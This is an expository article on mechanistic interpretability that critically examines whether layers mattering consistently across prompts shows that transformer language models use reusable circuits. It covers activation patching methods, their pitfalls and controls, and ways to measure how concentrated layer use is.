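# Layer Concentration as Evidence for Reusable Circuits in Transformer Language Models

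## Layers, circuits and the argument from concentration

A transformer language model predicts how a text continues by passing it through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these layers compute. One pattern they report is layer concentration, in which the layers whose internal states matter most for a given behaviour are the same few on prompt after prompt. In some studies, these layers are early in the stack. Researchers often infer from this pattern that the model has a circuit for the behaviour, meaning a small set of connected parts that it reuses whenever the behaviour is needed. The competing interpretation is that the model spreads the work over much of its depth.

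The choice between the two has practical consequences. Anyone who has found a reusable part can predict what the model will do on untried prompts, and can hope to change one behaviour without affecting others. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that methods for editing a model's knowledge, and some safety interventions, assume this kind of modularity.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

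The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector, the embedding, is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. With $x^{(l)}$ for the stream at one position on entry to layer $l$, the update is

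$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The two added terms come from a layer's attention block and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several attention heads working in parallel. At a given position, each head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads thus carry information from one token to another. The MLP block handles one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies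 by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The intermediate numbers are the neurons. In the usual design, the MLP block takes the stream as input after attention has added to it, though some models run the two blocks in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations.

This description of the architecture comes mostly from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It treats the residual stream as the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have written, with no processing of its own. A vector copied out of the stream after layer 6 therefore contains the contributions of every layer up to that point. What a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it, so a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2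 wrote without the layers in between having to pass it on. Many such exchanges can happen at once because a single head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

### An example task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification because the missing word is the indirect object, the person who receives something. Choosing the name that has occurred only once solves the task. On 100,000 examples, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on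 average.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains why the task became a standard test case. The answer is a single token, so scoring is easy, and experimenters can vary the names, places and sentence pattern in a controlled way. It is also easy to write a matched sentence that calls for a different answer, and activation patching, the field's main experimental tool, depends on such pairs. Patching copies an internal activation from the run that produces the behaviour (the clean run) into the run that does not (the corrupted run). The usual measure of success is recovery, the fraction of the gap between the two outputs that the copy closes.

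### What counts as a circuit

We can think of the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from one component to a later one that can read its output from the residual stream. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and their circuit for the indirect-object task contains 26 attention heads. Someone who claims to have found a circuit is therefore making a claim about both which components matter and which ones feed into which others.

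Calling a circuit "responsible for" a task requires a test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide one by defining a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. They accept that the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures how well the subgraph matches the full model.

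The word "circuit" is also used in other senses. Wang and colleagues note that in earlier work the nodes were features, meaningful directions in the model's internal space, which makes the circuit finer-grained. *CircuitProbe* (2026) uses the word for a contiguous block of layers, such as layers 6 to 11 of the model Phi-4. Duplicating those layers improved the model's scores on reasoning and mathematics. If a block of layers is already a circuit, then finding important layers is the same as finding a circuit, and there is nothing to infer. The argument from concentration therefore has content only when "circuit" means a subgraph of components.

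### Narrow in one unit, wide in another

A claim that a computation is localised is incomplete unless it specifies the unit. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the candidate units, of which full layers are the coarsest. Studies often begin with layers because there are so few that even a slow method can test every one. But a full layer encodes many features and plays many causal roles, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that layers have little explanatory power and serve better as starting points for finer work.

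Heads and neurons are smaller units than layers and far more numerous. The models that Li and Subramani examined have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Heads and neurons both tend to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look instead for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons or of residual stream dimensions that may correspond to a single concept. There are infinitely many directions, so finding a useful one usually requires training an extra tool. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, traces part of GPT-2's handling of lists to a subspace of only three dimensions. Token position is a separate consideration, since a component may matter at one word of a sentence and not at the others.

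The indirect-object circuit comes out differently on each of these measures. Its 26 heads are 18% of the 144 in GPT-2 small, but only 1.1% of the possible pairings of a head with a token position, because each head acts only at particular words. The circuit is also spread across layers, and nine of its heads alone occupy five layers, 7 to 11 counting from zero. Which layer looks important also depends on which position is examined. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched the same model's residual stream one layer and one position at a time. Patching at the indirect object's name gave positive recovery throughout the network, while the final position became the active site only by layers 10 and 11.

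*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a similar split. It studies a model's tendency to repeat the labels in its worked examples even when their meaning does not fit. In Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers of 8 heads each, patching a single layer recovered 47.8% of the effect at layer 7, 42.4% at layer 11, 25.9% at layer 10 and less than 11% at any other layer. Four heads carried most of the signal. The paper describes the circuit as "distributed across layers but sparse within each layer", though one could equally call three layers out of sixteen concentrated.

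How widely a difference between models is spread over positions can change with depth. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped internal states between a base model and a further-trained version of it to locate the difference between them. From layer 12 onward, swapping the states at the positions after the text under study was enough to transfer the difference. Below layer 12, the difference was spread across many positions, and swapping the states at all of them together had the clearest effect. Swapping only the states at the instruction positions before the text still transferred 34 to 48% of the difference at layers 6 to 10 when the base model received the further-trained model's states.

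### Three senses of reuse

Part of the field's stated aim is to find reusable circuits. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) take "reusable" to mean that manipulating the structure has systematic effects across many inputs and conditions. Researchers differ on how many inputs and conditions the term requires, and which ones.

The weakest sense is reuse across prompts of one task, where the same components are used when Mary and John are replaced by two other people. Li and Subramani measured it by extracting a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of nodes each time, and calculating the share of each circuit's nodes that appeared in at least half of the circuits. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, the median share was 88.6% under one of their two scoring methods. With neurons as nodes, it was 3.9%. So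 even in this sense, the amount of reuse measured for a given model and task depends on what counts as a node.

Reuse across formats is a stricter test, in which the problem stays the same but its presentation changes, for example from digits to words or from worked examples to an instruction. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ranked neurons by their importance for arithmetic in symbols, in code and in word problems. The top-ranked neurons formed a small core shared by all three formats, and lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) used an independently located circuit to predict, for each problem, whether a model's arithmetic carries over from one format to another.

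Reuse across tasks is the most ambitious claim. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that about 78% of the attention heads in the circuit for a question about coloured objects also belonged to the indirect-object circuit. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) altered the indirect-object sentences so that both names occur twice, which defeats the simple rule of choosing the name that occurs only once. It found that the model still used all 26 of the original nodes, with 120 edges between them instead of 110. The line between a new prompt and a new task is not always sharp, so whether this result counts as reuse in the first sense or the third is partly a matter of taste.

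None of the three follows from another. For example, a circuit could be used for every indirect-object sentence in English and for nothing else. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes that earlier work establishes that reuse can occur, but that nobody should presume either reuse or its failure in a new setting.

### The argument, and the rival view

Laid out in full, the reasoning from concentration to a reusable circuit has five steps.

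1. The same few layers matter most on most prompts.
2. Patching the activations at those layers restores the behaviour.
3. So those layers compute the behaviour.
4. So the model has a circuit for it.
5. So that circuit is reusable.

Steps 1 and 2 are observations. The evidence for step 1 is often a modal layer, the layer that has the largest effect on more prompts than any other. Step 3 infers that the computation happens where the intervention has its effect. Step 4 moves from a set of layers to a connected subgraph of components, and step 5 generalizes from the prompts in the experiment to others, in whichever of the three senses the researcher intends. The argument is appealing because one would expect the important layers to vary between prompts if the model put together its answer from different parts each time.

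Papers rarely spell out all five steps, but they often use parts of the argument. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task when an experimenter adds them to its residual stream. The layers where patching recovered most overlapped with the layers where adding the vector worked best, for instance layers 12 to 18 in a base version of Llama. The paper takes this as support for the view that the vectors act at specific processing bottlenecks rather than through a diffuse mechanism. It also applies the inference in reverse, taking the lower mean recovery in a Gemma model (0.101, against 0.275 to 0.295 in the Llama models) as a sign that Gemma spreads the effect over its layers. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) contains the early-layer version of step 1. Models trained to compare and sort without writing out intermediate steps had their causally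 important states in layers 1 to 7, with the effect fading in later layers. Models trained to write out the steps showed no clear pattern on those two tasks.

The rival view is that processing is diffuse, with many layers each contributing modestly to the stream and no small set of them solely responsible for the behaviour. This view has a long history in neuroscience and neural-network research. Millière and Buckner recount that neuroscientists once entertained the idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that would fire only at the thought of one's grandmother, but have largely abandoned it for the idea that patterns over many neurons represent each concept. Early neural-network researchers who disabled units at random found that performance declined gradually instead of collapsing, which they called graceful degradation.

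Recent work extends the idea from neurons to layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) restored hidden states layer by layer in the 36-layer Pythia-12B, on a prompt whose answer is "Seattle". The layers fell into two groups. Within each group the effect varied without a trend, which the paper interprets as knowledge spread over the group. This result comes from one prompt in one model; five smaller models gave the answer too little probability for a meaningful test. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching the residual stream at any single layer of LLaMA-2 13B recovered roughly nothing on average, and no layer stood out. The paper notes that this could reflect distributed processing or localised processing that the method missed, and that telling these apart would take further experiments, such as patching several consecutive layers together.

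Someone who thinks processing is diffuse can accept that some layers score higher than others, since one layer can score highest even when many have similar scores. The disagreement is about what other evidence we should expect to find.

| Observation | If there is a reusable circuit | If processing is diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each layer | A few high peaks and little elsewhere | Modest effects over many layers |
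| Most important layer, prompt by prompt | Stays the same, by a clear margin | Moves about, or wins narrowly |
| Patching one layer | Recovers much of the behaviour | Recovers little; patching more layers recovers more |
| Removing the important components | The behaviour fails | The behaviour weakens by degrees |
| New wording, format or task | The same components do the same work | The mix of components shifts |

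Both columns describe extremes, and a model can sit near one of them for layers and near the other for neurons.

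## Restoring a behaviour by activation patching

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument from concentration go from a successful patch to the claim that the patched layers compute the behaviour. The strength of that inference depends mostly on which activations the experimenter copies. Some versions of the experiment succeed at every layer of any transformer, so their success doesn't show which layers compute the behaviour.

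### Three runs and a ratio

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three forward passes, each a run of the model from input text to output scores. Its example is a question about a landmark.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the right next word is "Paris". The experimenter stores the activations of the components under study.
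2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter records the output, which should favour "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen component the experimenter overwrites the activation with the stored one from the clean run. The rest of the model then computes its output from the altered value.

If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation carried enough information about the Eiffel Tower to change the answer. The experimenter repeats the third pass for every layer, or every head, and plots the results.

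To score each patch, researchers usually start from the logit difference (LD), which is the right answer's logit minus the logit of the answer to the corrupted prompt. Here that is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Recovery is then

$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 6, and the patch closes 4.5 of it, so R = 4.5/6 = 0.75. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that restores the clean output scores 1.

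The two prompts should be as similar as possible. To continue either sentence, the model also has to detect that the text is English and that a place name should come next. Components that do this behave much the same in both runs, so copying their activations has little effect, and the experimenter can study one computation without understanding the others. However, patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the prompts. A short list of important layers may therefore partly reflect how similar the prompts were, and a less similar pair might produce a longer list.

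A positive R also doesn't guarantee that the patch restored the right answer. In the worked case, a patch that scrambled the output until both cities had equal logits would move the logit difference from −2 to 0, giving R = 0.33. With a symmetric pair, where the logit difference runs from −3 to 3, the same damage would give R = 0.5. Moderate recoveries are therefore worth checking against the patched model's output.

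### Why recoveries do not add up to one

Recoveries can't be read as each layer's share of the effect, because each comes from a separate run in which everything upstream of the patch, and everything alongside it, is still corrupted. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, each scores 1 and the sum is 2. If the model needs both, each scores 0 alone, although patching them together would score 1. Components that work in sequence can also score 1 each, because restoring one restores those after it. In the Pythia-1B results from *In-Context Fixation*, the recoveries of the three best layers alone add up to 116%.

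Patching more components can reduce recovery. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) studied how models follow a rule in the prompt, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". In Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, copying the outputs of all attention heads in layers 32 to 43 recovered only 9% of the gap. Copying a group of ten of those heads, built up one head at a time, recovered 58%. The remaining heads evidently counteracted much of the effect of those ten when they were copied too.

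Recovery can exceed 1 because models often contain components that lower the score of the correct answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. In a clean run, these harmful components partly cancel the helpful ones. A patch that restores a helpful component without the harmful one that offsets it can push the logit difference above its clean value. In the worked case, a patched logit difference of 5 would give R = 1.17. If a patch restores only a harmful component, the logit difference falls below its corrupted value and R is negative.

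Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, report recoveries both above 100% and below zero. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer for tables of numbers. It uses rows with known labels to predict the label of a new row, so R is calculated from the predicted number instead of the logit difference. The version they studied has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. One task was y = a·b + c, with b altered in the corrupted run. Restoring the attention output at b's position gave more than 100% recovery in layers 0 to 4. In another task, the model had to predict the square of the sum of 50 features. Restoring one head at layer 17 gave −25.5%, and restoring another at layer 13 gave −18.5%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two runs had diverged so much by those layers that the clean activations disrupted the corrupted run's computation.

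The formula also becomes unreliable when the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs is small. In the 50-feature task, Gupta and colleagues replaced 25 of the features with random values. The positive and negative changes cancelled, leaving an average gap of about −0.05. Shifting ten features by 3 instead gave a gap of −1.81. A patch that moved the output by 0.02 would change it by about 1% of the larger gap but 40% of the smaller one. The apparent peaks under random replacement changed with the random seed and did not restore the output in a consistent direction, so Gupta and colleagues set those results aside.

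### Copying the stream or copying a layer's output

"Patching layer 5" can mean either overwriting the whole residual stream after layer 5 or overwriting only what layer 5 adds to it.

If $H^{(l)}$ is the whole residual stream after layer $l$, and $F_l$ is the function the later layers compute, then the clean run's output is $F_l(H^{(l)}_{\text{clean}})$. When the experimenter copies the clean stream into the corrupted run at every token position, the later layers receive the same input as in the clean run. The patched output is therefore also $F_l(H^{(l)}_{\text{clean}})$, and R = 1. This follows from the architecture alone, so it holds at every depth and for any task on which the clean and corrupted outputs differ.

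Gupta and colleagues ran this experiment on TabPFN. They replaced the full residual stream after each layer and recovered about 100% every time, which they call "consistent with a highly distributed representation". But a model that did all of its computation in a single layer would also have shown about 100% recovery at every layer.

Copying the stream at one position is more informative, though also easier to misinterpret. Imagine a 12-layer model that answers the landmark question with only two components, and treat the landmark's name as a single token. An MLP block in layer 3 looks up the city at the landmark's position. A head in layer 8 copies the city to the final position, where the model produces its answer. The different patches would give these recoveries:

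| What the experimenter copies | Layers 1–2 | Layer 3 | Layers 4–7 | Layer 8 | Layers 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after the layer, all positions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stream after the layer, landmark's position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stream after the layer, final position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The layer's own output, all positions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row shows which two layers have any effect. The landmark is the only word that differs between the prompts, so copying the stream at its position before layer 1 has the same effect as changing the word itself, and recovery starts at 1. It stays there until another position has received the information, and it doesn't change at layer 3, where the lookup happens.

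An experimenter who patched only the landmark's position would report that layers 1 to 7 matter and the rest do not, and would get the same result for the Colosseum, the Taj Mahal and every other landmark. People take this kind of early-layer concentration as a sign of a reusable circuit, but six of the seven layers here are idle. A high early curve at a changed token shows that the information is still at that position. The early-layer result in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* has the shape this effect would produce. One would have to rule out this explanation before concluding that a model computes something in its early layers.

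Single-position patches can show roughly when information moves. In the multiplication task, Gupta and colleagues copied the attention output one position at a time. Patching the altered feature b recovered the most in the first five layers. Patching the label's position, from which the model takes its prediction, recovered almost nothing early on, but it recovered more than patching b by layer 13 and about 100% at layer 17.

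Thavarasa and Sukumar ran Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, with activations copied from a prompt containing a different number, chosen so that the answer should change. Copying activations at the number's position flipped the answer in 83% of cases at layer 14, 75% at layer 15, and none by layer 20. Copying them at the final position flipped it almost every time at layers 21 and 22. They conclude that the model first evaluates the condition at the number's position, in layers 14 and 15, and later moves the result to the final position.

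The evidence that the model moves information from the number's position is stronger than the evidence for where it evaluates the number. The two prompts differ only in the number. If the patch copies the whole residual stream at that position, patching before the first layer turns one prompt into the other and should flip the answer every time. In that case, 83% cannot be the highest value across the whole network, and layers 14 and 15 are better described as the last layers at which the number's position still matters much. The model could have compared the number with 5 well before then, or moved the number first and compared it afterwards.

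Patching a layer's own output avoids most of this trouble, but a high score still doesn't show whether the layer computes a result or only relays it, because the layer's output in the clean run depends on the outputs of earlier layers. In the imaginary model, layer 8 scores 1 even though it only passes on a result from layer 3. Distinguishing the two cases requires tracing the connections between components.

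### Choosing the metric and the corruption

Some studies measure probability instead of logit difference, which changes the fraction that a patch appears to recover. If the model were choosing between only two cities, logit differences of 4, −2 and 2.5 would correspond to probabilities for "Paris" of about 0.98, 0.12 and 0.92. A patch that recovers 0.75 of the lost logit difference would then recover 0.93 of the lost probability. When the probability is near 1, large changes in the logit difference barely change it, so partial restoration can look almost complete.

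Zhang and Nanda also found that probability can miss components that hurt performance. One reason is that the right answer's probability in the corrupted run is often already close to 0, so it can't fall much further, whereas a logit difference has no lower limit. They recommend logit difference. They also tested the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's entire output distribution with that of the clean run.

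Logit difference also has a weakness, because it compares only two words. It rises if the score for "Rome" drops while the score for "Paris" stays the same, and it can be large even when the model would output neither. Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore counted an answer as flipped only if the two permitted answers together held at least 30% of the probability, which would exclude a patch that wrecked the model's output.

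The choice of corruption can matter even more. One method adds random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The other swaps the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens, such as one landmark for another. Meng and colleagues (2022) used noise and argued that GPT models recall facts mainly in middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with both methods, using 145 pairs of factual prompts.

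Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With word replacement, the peak was barely noticeable, whichever metric was used. Across the settings tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. A researcher could therefore conclude that factual recall in GPT-2 XL is concentrated or that it is not, depending on whether they used noise or replacement. But for some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave the more concentrated result.

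The methods also disagree about individual heads. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, corrupting the second mention of the repeated name. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the metric, each method found a different set of six heads out of the 13 in the main groups they were looking for. Each missed at least two of the three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. Every head they found in these groups belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, so patching single heads was better at avoiding false positives than at finding all the heads.

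Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur on real text, where its usual mechanisms fail. As evidence, they point to a head in the first layer that normally attends from the second mention of the name to the first, and so signals that the name has occurred twice. Under noise, this attention largely disappeared, and restoring the head seemed to harm performance. They think noise disturbs early layers most because those layers receive the noisy embeddings directly. Claims that early layers are important should therefore be tested with word replacement as well.

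### Single layers and windows

In the GPT-2 XL experiments, Zhang and Nanda followed earlier work by restoring five adjacent MLP blocks together and sliding this window through the network. They found that this method made processing look more localised than patching the layers individually and adding up the effects.

Suppose five neighbouring blocks each supply a fifth of a signal, and a later component responds only when the whole signal is present. Restoring all five blocks restores the behaviour fully, but restoring any one of them has no effect. The window plot therefore shows a tall peak where the single-layer plot is flat. The peak correctly indicates that the five blocks together are sufficient, but each contributes equally.

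Using five-layer windows also blurs the location. A single important block falls inside five overlapping windows and raises the score of each, so the plot shows a broad hump even though only one block matters. A peak therefore identifies a group of neighbouring layers. Five layers are about a tenth of GPT-2 XL's 48 but more than 40% of GPT-2 small's 12, so the peak narrows the location much less in the smaller model.

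Patching a window of layers is still useful because it often finds work that several layers share, which single-layer patches can miss. But a window result can't support the claim that one layer is responsible for the behaviour, and it isn't comparable with single-layer results from another study. It would help if papers reported both. When the patch replaces the whole residual stream at all positions, patching a window has the same effect as patching its last layer alone, because the last patch overwrites the effect of the earlier ones.

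### Checking the donor

The run that supplies the copied activation is often called the donor. A donor activation contains everything the model has stored at that point, most of which is unrelated to the question under study. Inserting it may also change the output just by disturbing the model. Researchers use several controls to separate these effects from the one they want to measure.

The simplest control is to take the activation from the wrong prompt. If a patch at layer 5 restores the answer, the experimenter can shuffle the clean runs so that each corrupted run receives its layer 5 activation from an unrelated one. If recovery stays just as high, the effect did not depend on the content of the original activation. Thavarasa and Sukumar patched in activations from an unrelated item and found that this flipped the answer only about 4% of the time. A random vector of matching size flipped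 it about 2% of the time, after they excluded patches that destroyed the output.

Another control keeps the donor but changes the location patched. If ten heads recover 58%, that result means little until we know how much ten random heads from the same layers would recover. This comparison is especially important when the experimenters chose the heads for their large effects, since the best ten out of many will look good partly by luck. Directions in the residual stream need the same control. Thavarasa and Sukumar found that a direction they had fitted to the truth of the condition recovered 67% of the gap, compared with 3% for a random direction of equal size.

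Even with both controls, an experimenter may misidentify the information that a patch carries. In the dog-and-cat task, a false condition normally goes with the answer "cat". A patch that turns "dog" into "cat" might be carrying either one. Thavarasa and Sukumar separated them by also using prompts in which the rule was reversed:

| Prompt | Rule | Condition | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If greater than 5, dog; otherwise cat | True | Dog |
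| Donor with a new number | If greater than 5, dog; otherwise cat | False | Cat |
| Donor with a reversed rule | If greater than 5, cat; otherwise dog | True | Cat |
| Donor with both changes | If greater than 5, cat; otherwise dog | False | Dog |

They copied the residual stream at the final position from each donor run into the base run of Gemma-3-4B. In layers 20 to 22, the donor with only a reversed rule never changed the answer, although its own answer was "cat". The donor with both changes turned "dog" into "cat" in 97 to 100% of cases, although its own answer was "dog". So in these layers, the patch carried something about the condition. At layer 23, the donor with only a reversed rule changed the answer 99% of the time, and the donor with both changes never did. An ordinary pair of clean and corrupted prompts would have given high recovery both in layers 20 to 22 and at layer 23,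 so it would not have shown that the patched content had changed.

They fixed their criteria before running the full set of experiments, and 17 of 18 combinations of model and language met them. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, which had a flip rate of 0.57 when the criterion required 0.6. The results don't show whether the donor's stream carries the truth value or the number itself, because every prompt with a false condition also has a number no greater than 5.

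The search for directions that would switch the answer word needed a further control. A small set of directions fitted to "dog" and "cat" switched those two words perfectly on prompts outside the fitting data, in all three models. The same directions had almost no effect on another pair of words. Without the test on that other pair, the perfect recovery would have suggested a general mechanism for routing answers.

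### Full recovery for some tasks and none for others

The function-vector study, *Steerable but Not Decodable*, appears to show a clear case of localisation. It covers 12 simple tasks, such as giving the past tense of a verb, in six models with 32 to 42 layers. Each task has eight wordings, or templates. In the patching experiment, the clean run had a function vector from the matching template, and the corrupted run had one from a different template. The experiment copied the residual stream one layer at a time, recorded the share of correct outputs, and kept the best layer's score for each task and model. The results for seven of the tasks follow, with a score of at least 0.99 counted as full recovery.

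| Task | Models with full recovery at some layer | Best score in the other models tested |
|---|---|---|
| First letter of a word | 5 of 6 | 0.93 |
| Past tense | 5 of 6 | 0.80 |
| Plural | 3 of 6 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Antonym | 3 of 6 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| English to Spanish | 0 of 6 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Reversing a sentence's sentiment | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Spelling a word backwards | 0 of 3 | 0 |

In the paper's interpretation, the computation for easy tasks is concentrated at specific layers, and hard tasks have no localised computation to recover. There are several reasons to be cautious about this interpretation.

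One limitation is that the score is plain accuracy, which doesn't subtract what the corrupted run would have got right without any patch. That could be a lot. In the base version of Llama, vectors from other templates gave 74.4% accuracy on antonyms, while vectors from the matching template gave 73.8%, so on average there was almost no gap for a patch to close. Even when every patched run is right, we can't tell from the score how much the patch contributed.

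The zeros are also puzzling. Copying the whole stream after the last layer should reproduce the clean run's answer, so a score of zero at every layer suggests that the clean run was wrong on those items, or that the patch covered less than the whole stream. For spelling words backwards, the clean run may well have been wrong, since function vectors reached at most 39% accuracy on that task in any model. If so, there was no behaviour to restore, and we learn nothing about whether the processing was localised. Translation into Spanish is harder to explain. Patching recovered nothing at any layer, but the task was not too hard for the method, since function vectors performed it with 83% accuracy in base Llama.

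The location of the successful patches also does little to support the argument from early layers. Scores first passed 0.5 mostly in the middle or late layers. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama, they did so in layers 24 to 32, whereas function vectors worked best at around layer 11 or 12 on average. That model therefore lacks the overlap between the two that the paper cites as evidence of processing bottlenecks. We would also expect copying the stream to succeed near the top of the network, since the answer is nearly complete by then.

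### A null result and a broken patch

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, which found no important layer in LLaMA-2 13B, used 300 questions with a right or wrong answer attached. One question was about calling an ambulance in the United States, with "911" as the right answer and "999" as the wrong one. The experiment copied the residual stream from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one, one layer at a time. Mean recovery in LLaMA-2 was −0.01 in the middle layers and −0.05 in the late ones, compared with 0.21 and 0.16 in Mistral 7B.

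These averages were near zero, but the standard deviations were between 0.95 and 0.97, so many individual patches must have had large effects, some positive and some negative.

A more basic problem is that the experiment, as the paper describes it, must give a recovery of 1 at every layer, whether the model handles the question in one layer or in all 40. The two runs differ only in their last token, and a position in these models can't receive information from later positions, so the streams at all earlier positions are identical in the two runs. Copying the clean run's stream at the last position therefore makes the whole state identical to the clean run's. Means near zero point to a fault in the patch or the scoring, or to prompts that differed in more than their last token. The paper is already cautious about its null result, but on this description, the null isn't even weak evidence for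 distributed processing.

A third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, gave the opposite result, with uniformly high recovery across the network (a mean of 1.13 in the middle layers and 1.01 in the late ones). The paper traces this to a programming error. StableLM's code organises its layers differently from the other models' code, so the stored states were matched to the wrong layers, and the patch inserted a nearly finished state at every depth. The paper rightly excludes the model from its conclusions.

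Its other reasons for rejecting the result are weaker. It argues that a patch at the first layer can't supply the computation that later layers perform, but the model's own later layers still perform that computation after the patch. It also argues that recovery can't legitimately exceed 1, but in the TabPFN results, ordinary patches of single components produced recoveries above 1. A flat line at 1 is what a correct patch should have produced in this experiment. The spread of the scores is a better sign of trouble, because a correct patch would have scored 1 on every question, while StableLM's scores had standard deviations of 0.80 and 0.89.

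Two quick checks would catch errors like these. Copying a run's activations back into the same run should change nothing, and copying the whole stream at all positions from the clean run should give a recovery of 1 at every layer. Both checks are worth running even when the code finishes normally. In earlier versions of this study's code, the functions that inserted the patch interfered with the ones the software library used to collect hidden states, which sometimes produced invalid numbers without an error message.

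## Measuring how concentrated layer use is

Step 1 of the argument from concentration is that the same few layers matter most on most prompts. To test this, we need to measure how many layers are involved and on how many prompts they matter most. There seems to be no standard way to do this, and "modal layer usage" has no agreed definition, so the definitions below are working ones.

### From scores to a modal layer

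The starting point is a table with one row per prompt and one column per layer. Each cell holds a score, $s_{i,l}$, for how much layer $l$ mattered on prompt $i$. The score might be the recovery from patching that layer, or an estimate of it. The peak layer for a prompt is the layer with the highest score in its row:

$$\text{peak}_i = \arg\max_l s_{i,l}$$

Let $v_l$ be the fraction of prompts whose peak is at layer $l$. The modal layer is the layer with the largest $v_l$, and the modal share is that largest value.

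The modal share ignores how the other votes fall. Entropy takes them into account. For a model with $L$ layers,

$$H = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} v_l \log_2 v_l$$

where a layer with no votes contributes 0. H is 0 bits if every prompt peaks at the same layer and $\log_2 L$ bits if all layers win equally often. Dividing H by $\log_2 L$ gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 whatever the depth of the model. Another way to read H is through $2^H$, the effective number of layers. This is the number of equally popular layers that would produce the same entropy.

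Suppose a researcher tests a 12-layer model on ten prompts. Layer 2 is the peak layer on seven of them, and layers 1, 3 and 9 are the peak layer on one each. The modal layer is layer 2 and the modal share is 0.7. The entropy is

$$H = -0.7\log_2 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 \text{ bits}$$

Since $\log_2 12$ is 3.58, the normalised entropy is 0.38. The effective number of layers is $2^{1.36}$, or about 2.6.

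Entropy ignores the order of the layers, so it would be the same if the three stray votes had gone to layers 6, 9 and 12. It therefore misses the fact that nine of the ten peaks lie within one layer of layer 2, which matters to a researcher interested in early layers. A small sample also tends to make layer use look more concentrated than it is. With ten prompts, only about seven of the 12 layers would receive any votes even if every layer were equally likely to be the peak. The same normalised entropy also means different things at different depths. In a model with 96 layers, 0.38 would correspond to nearly six effective layers.

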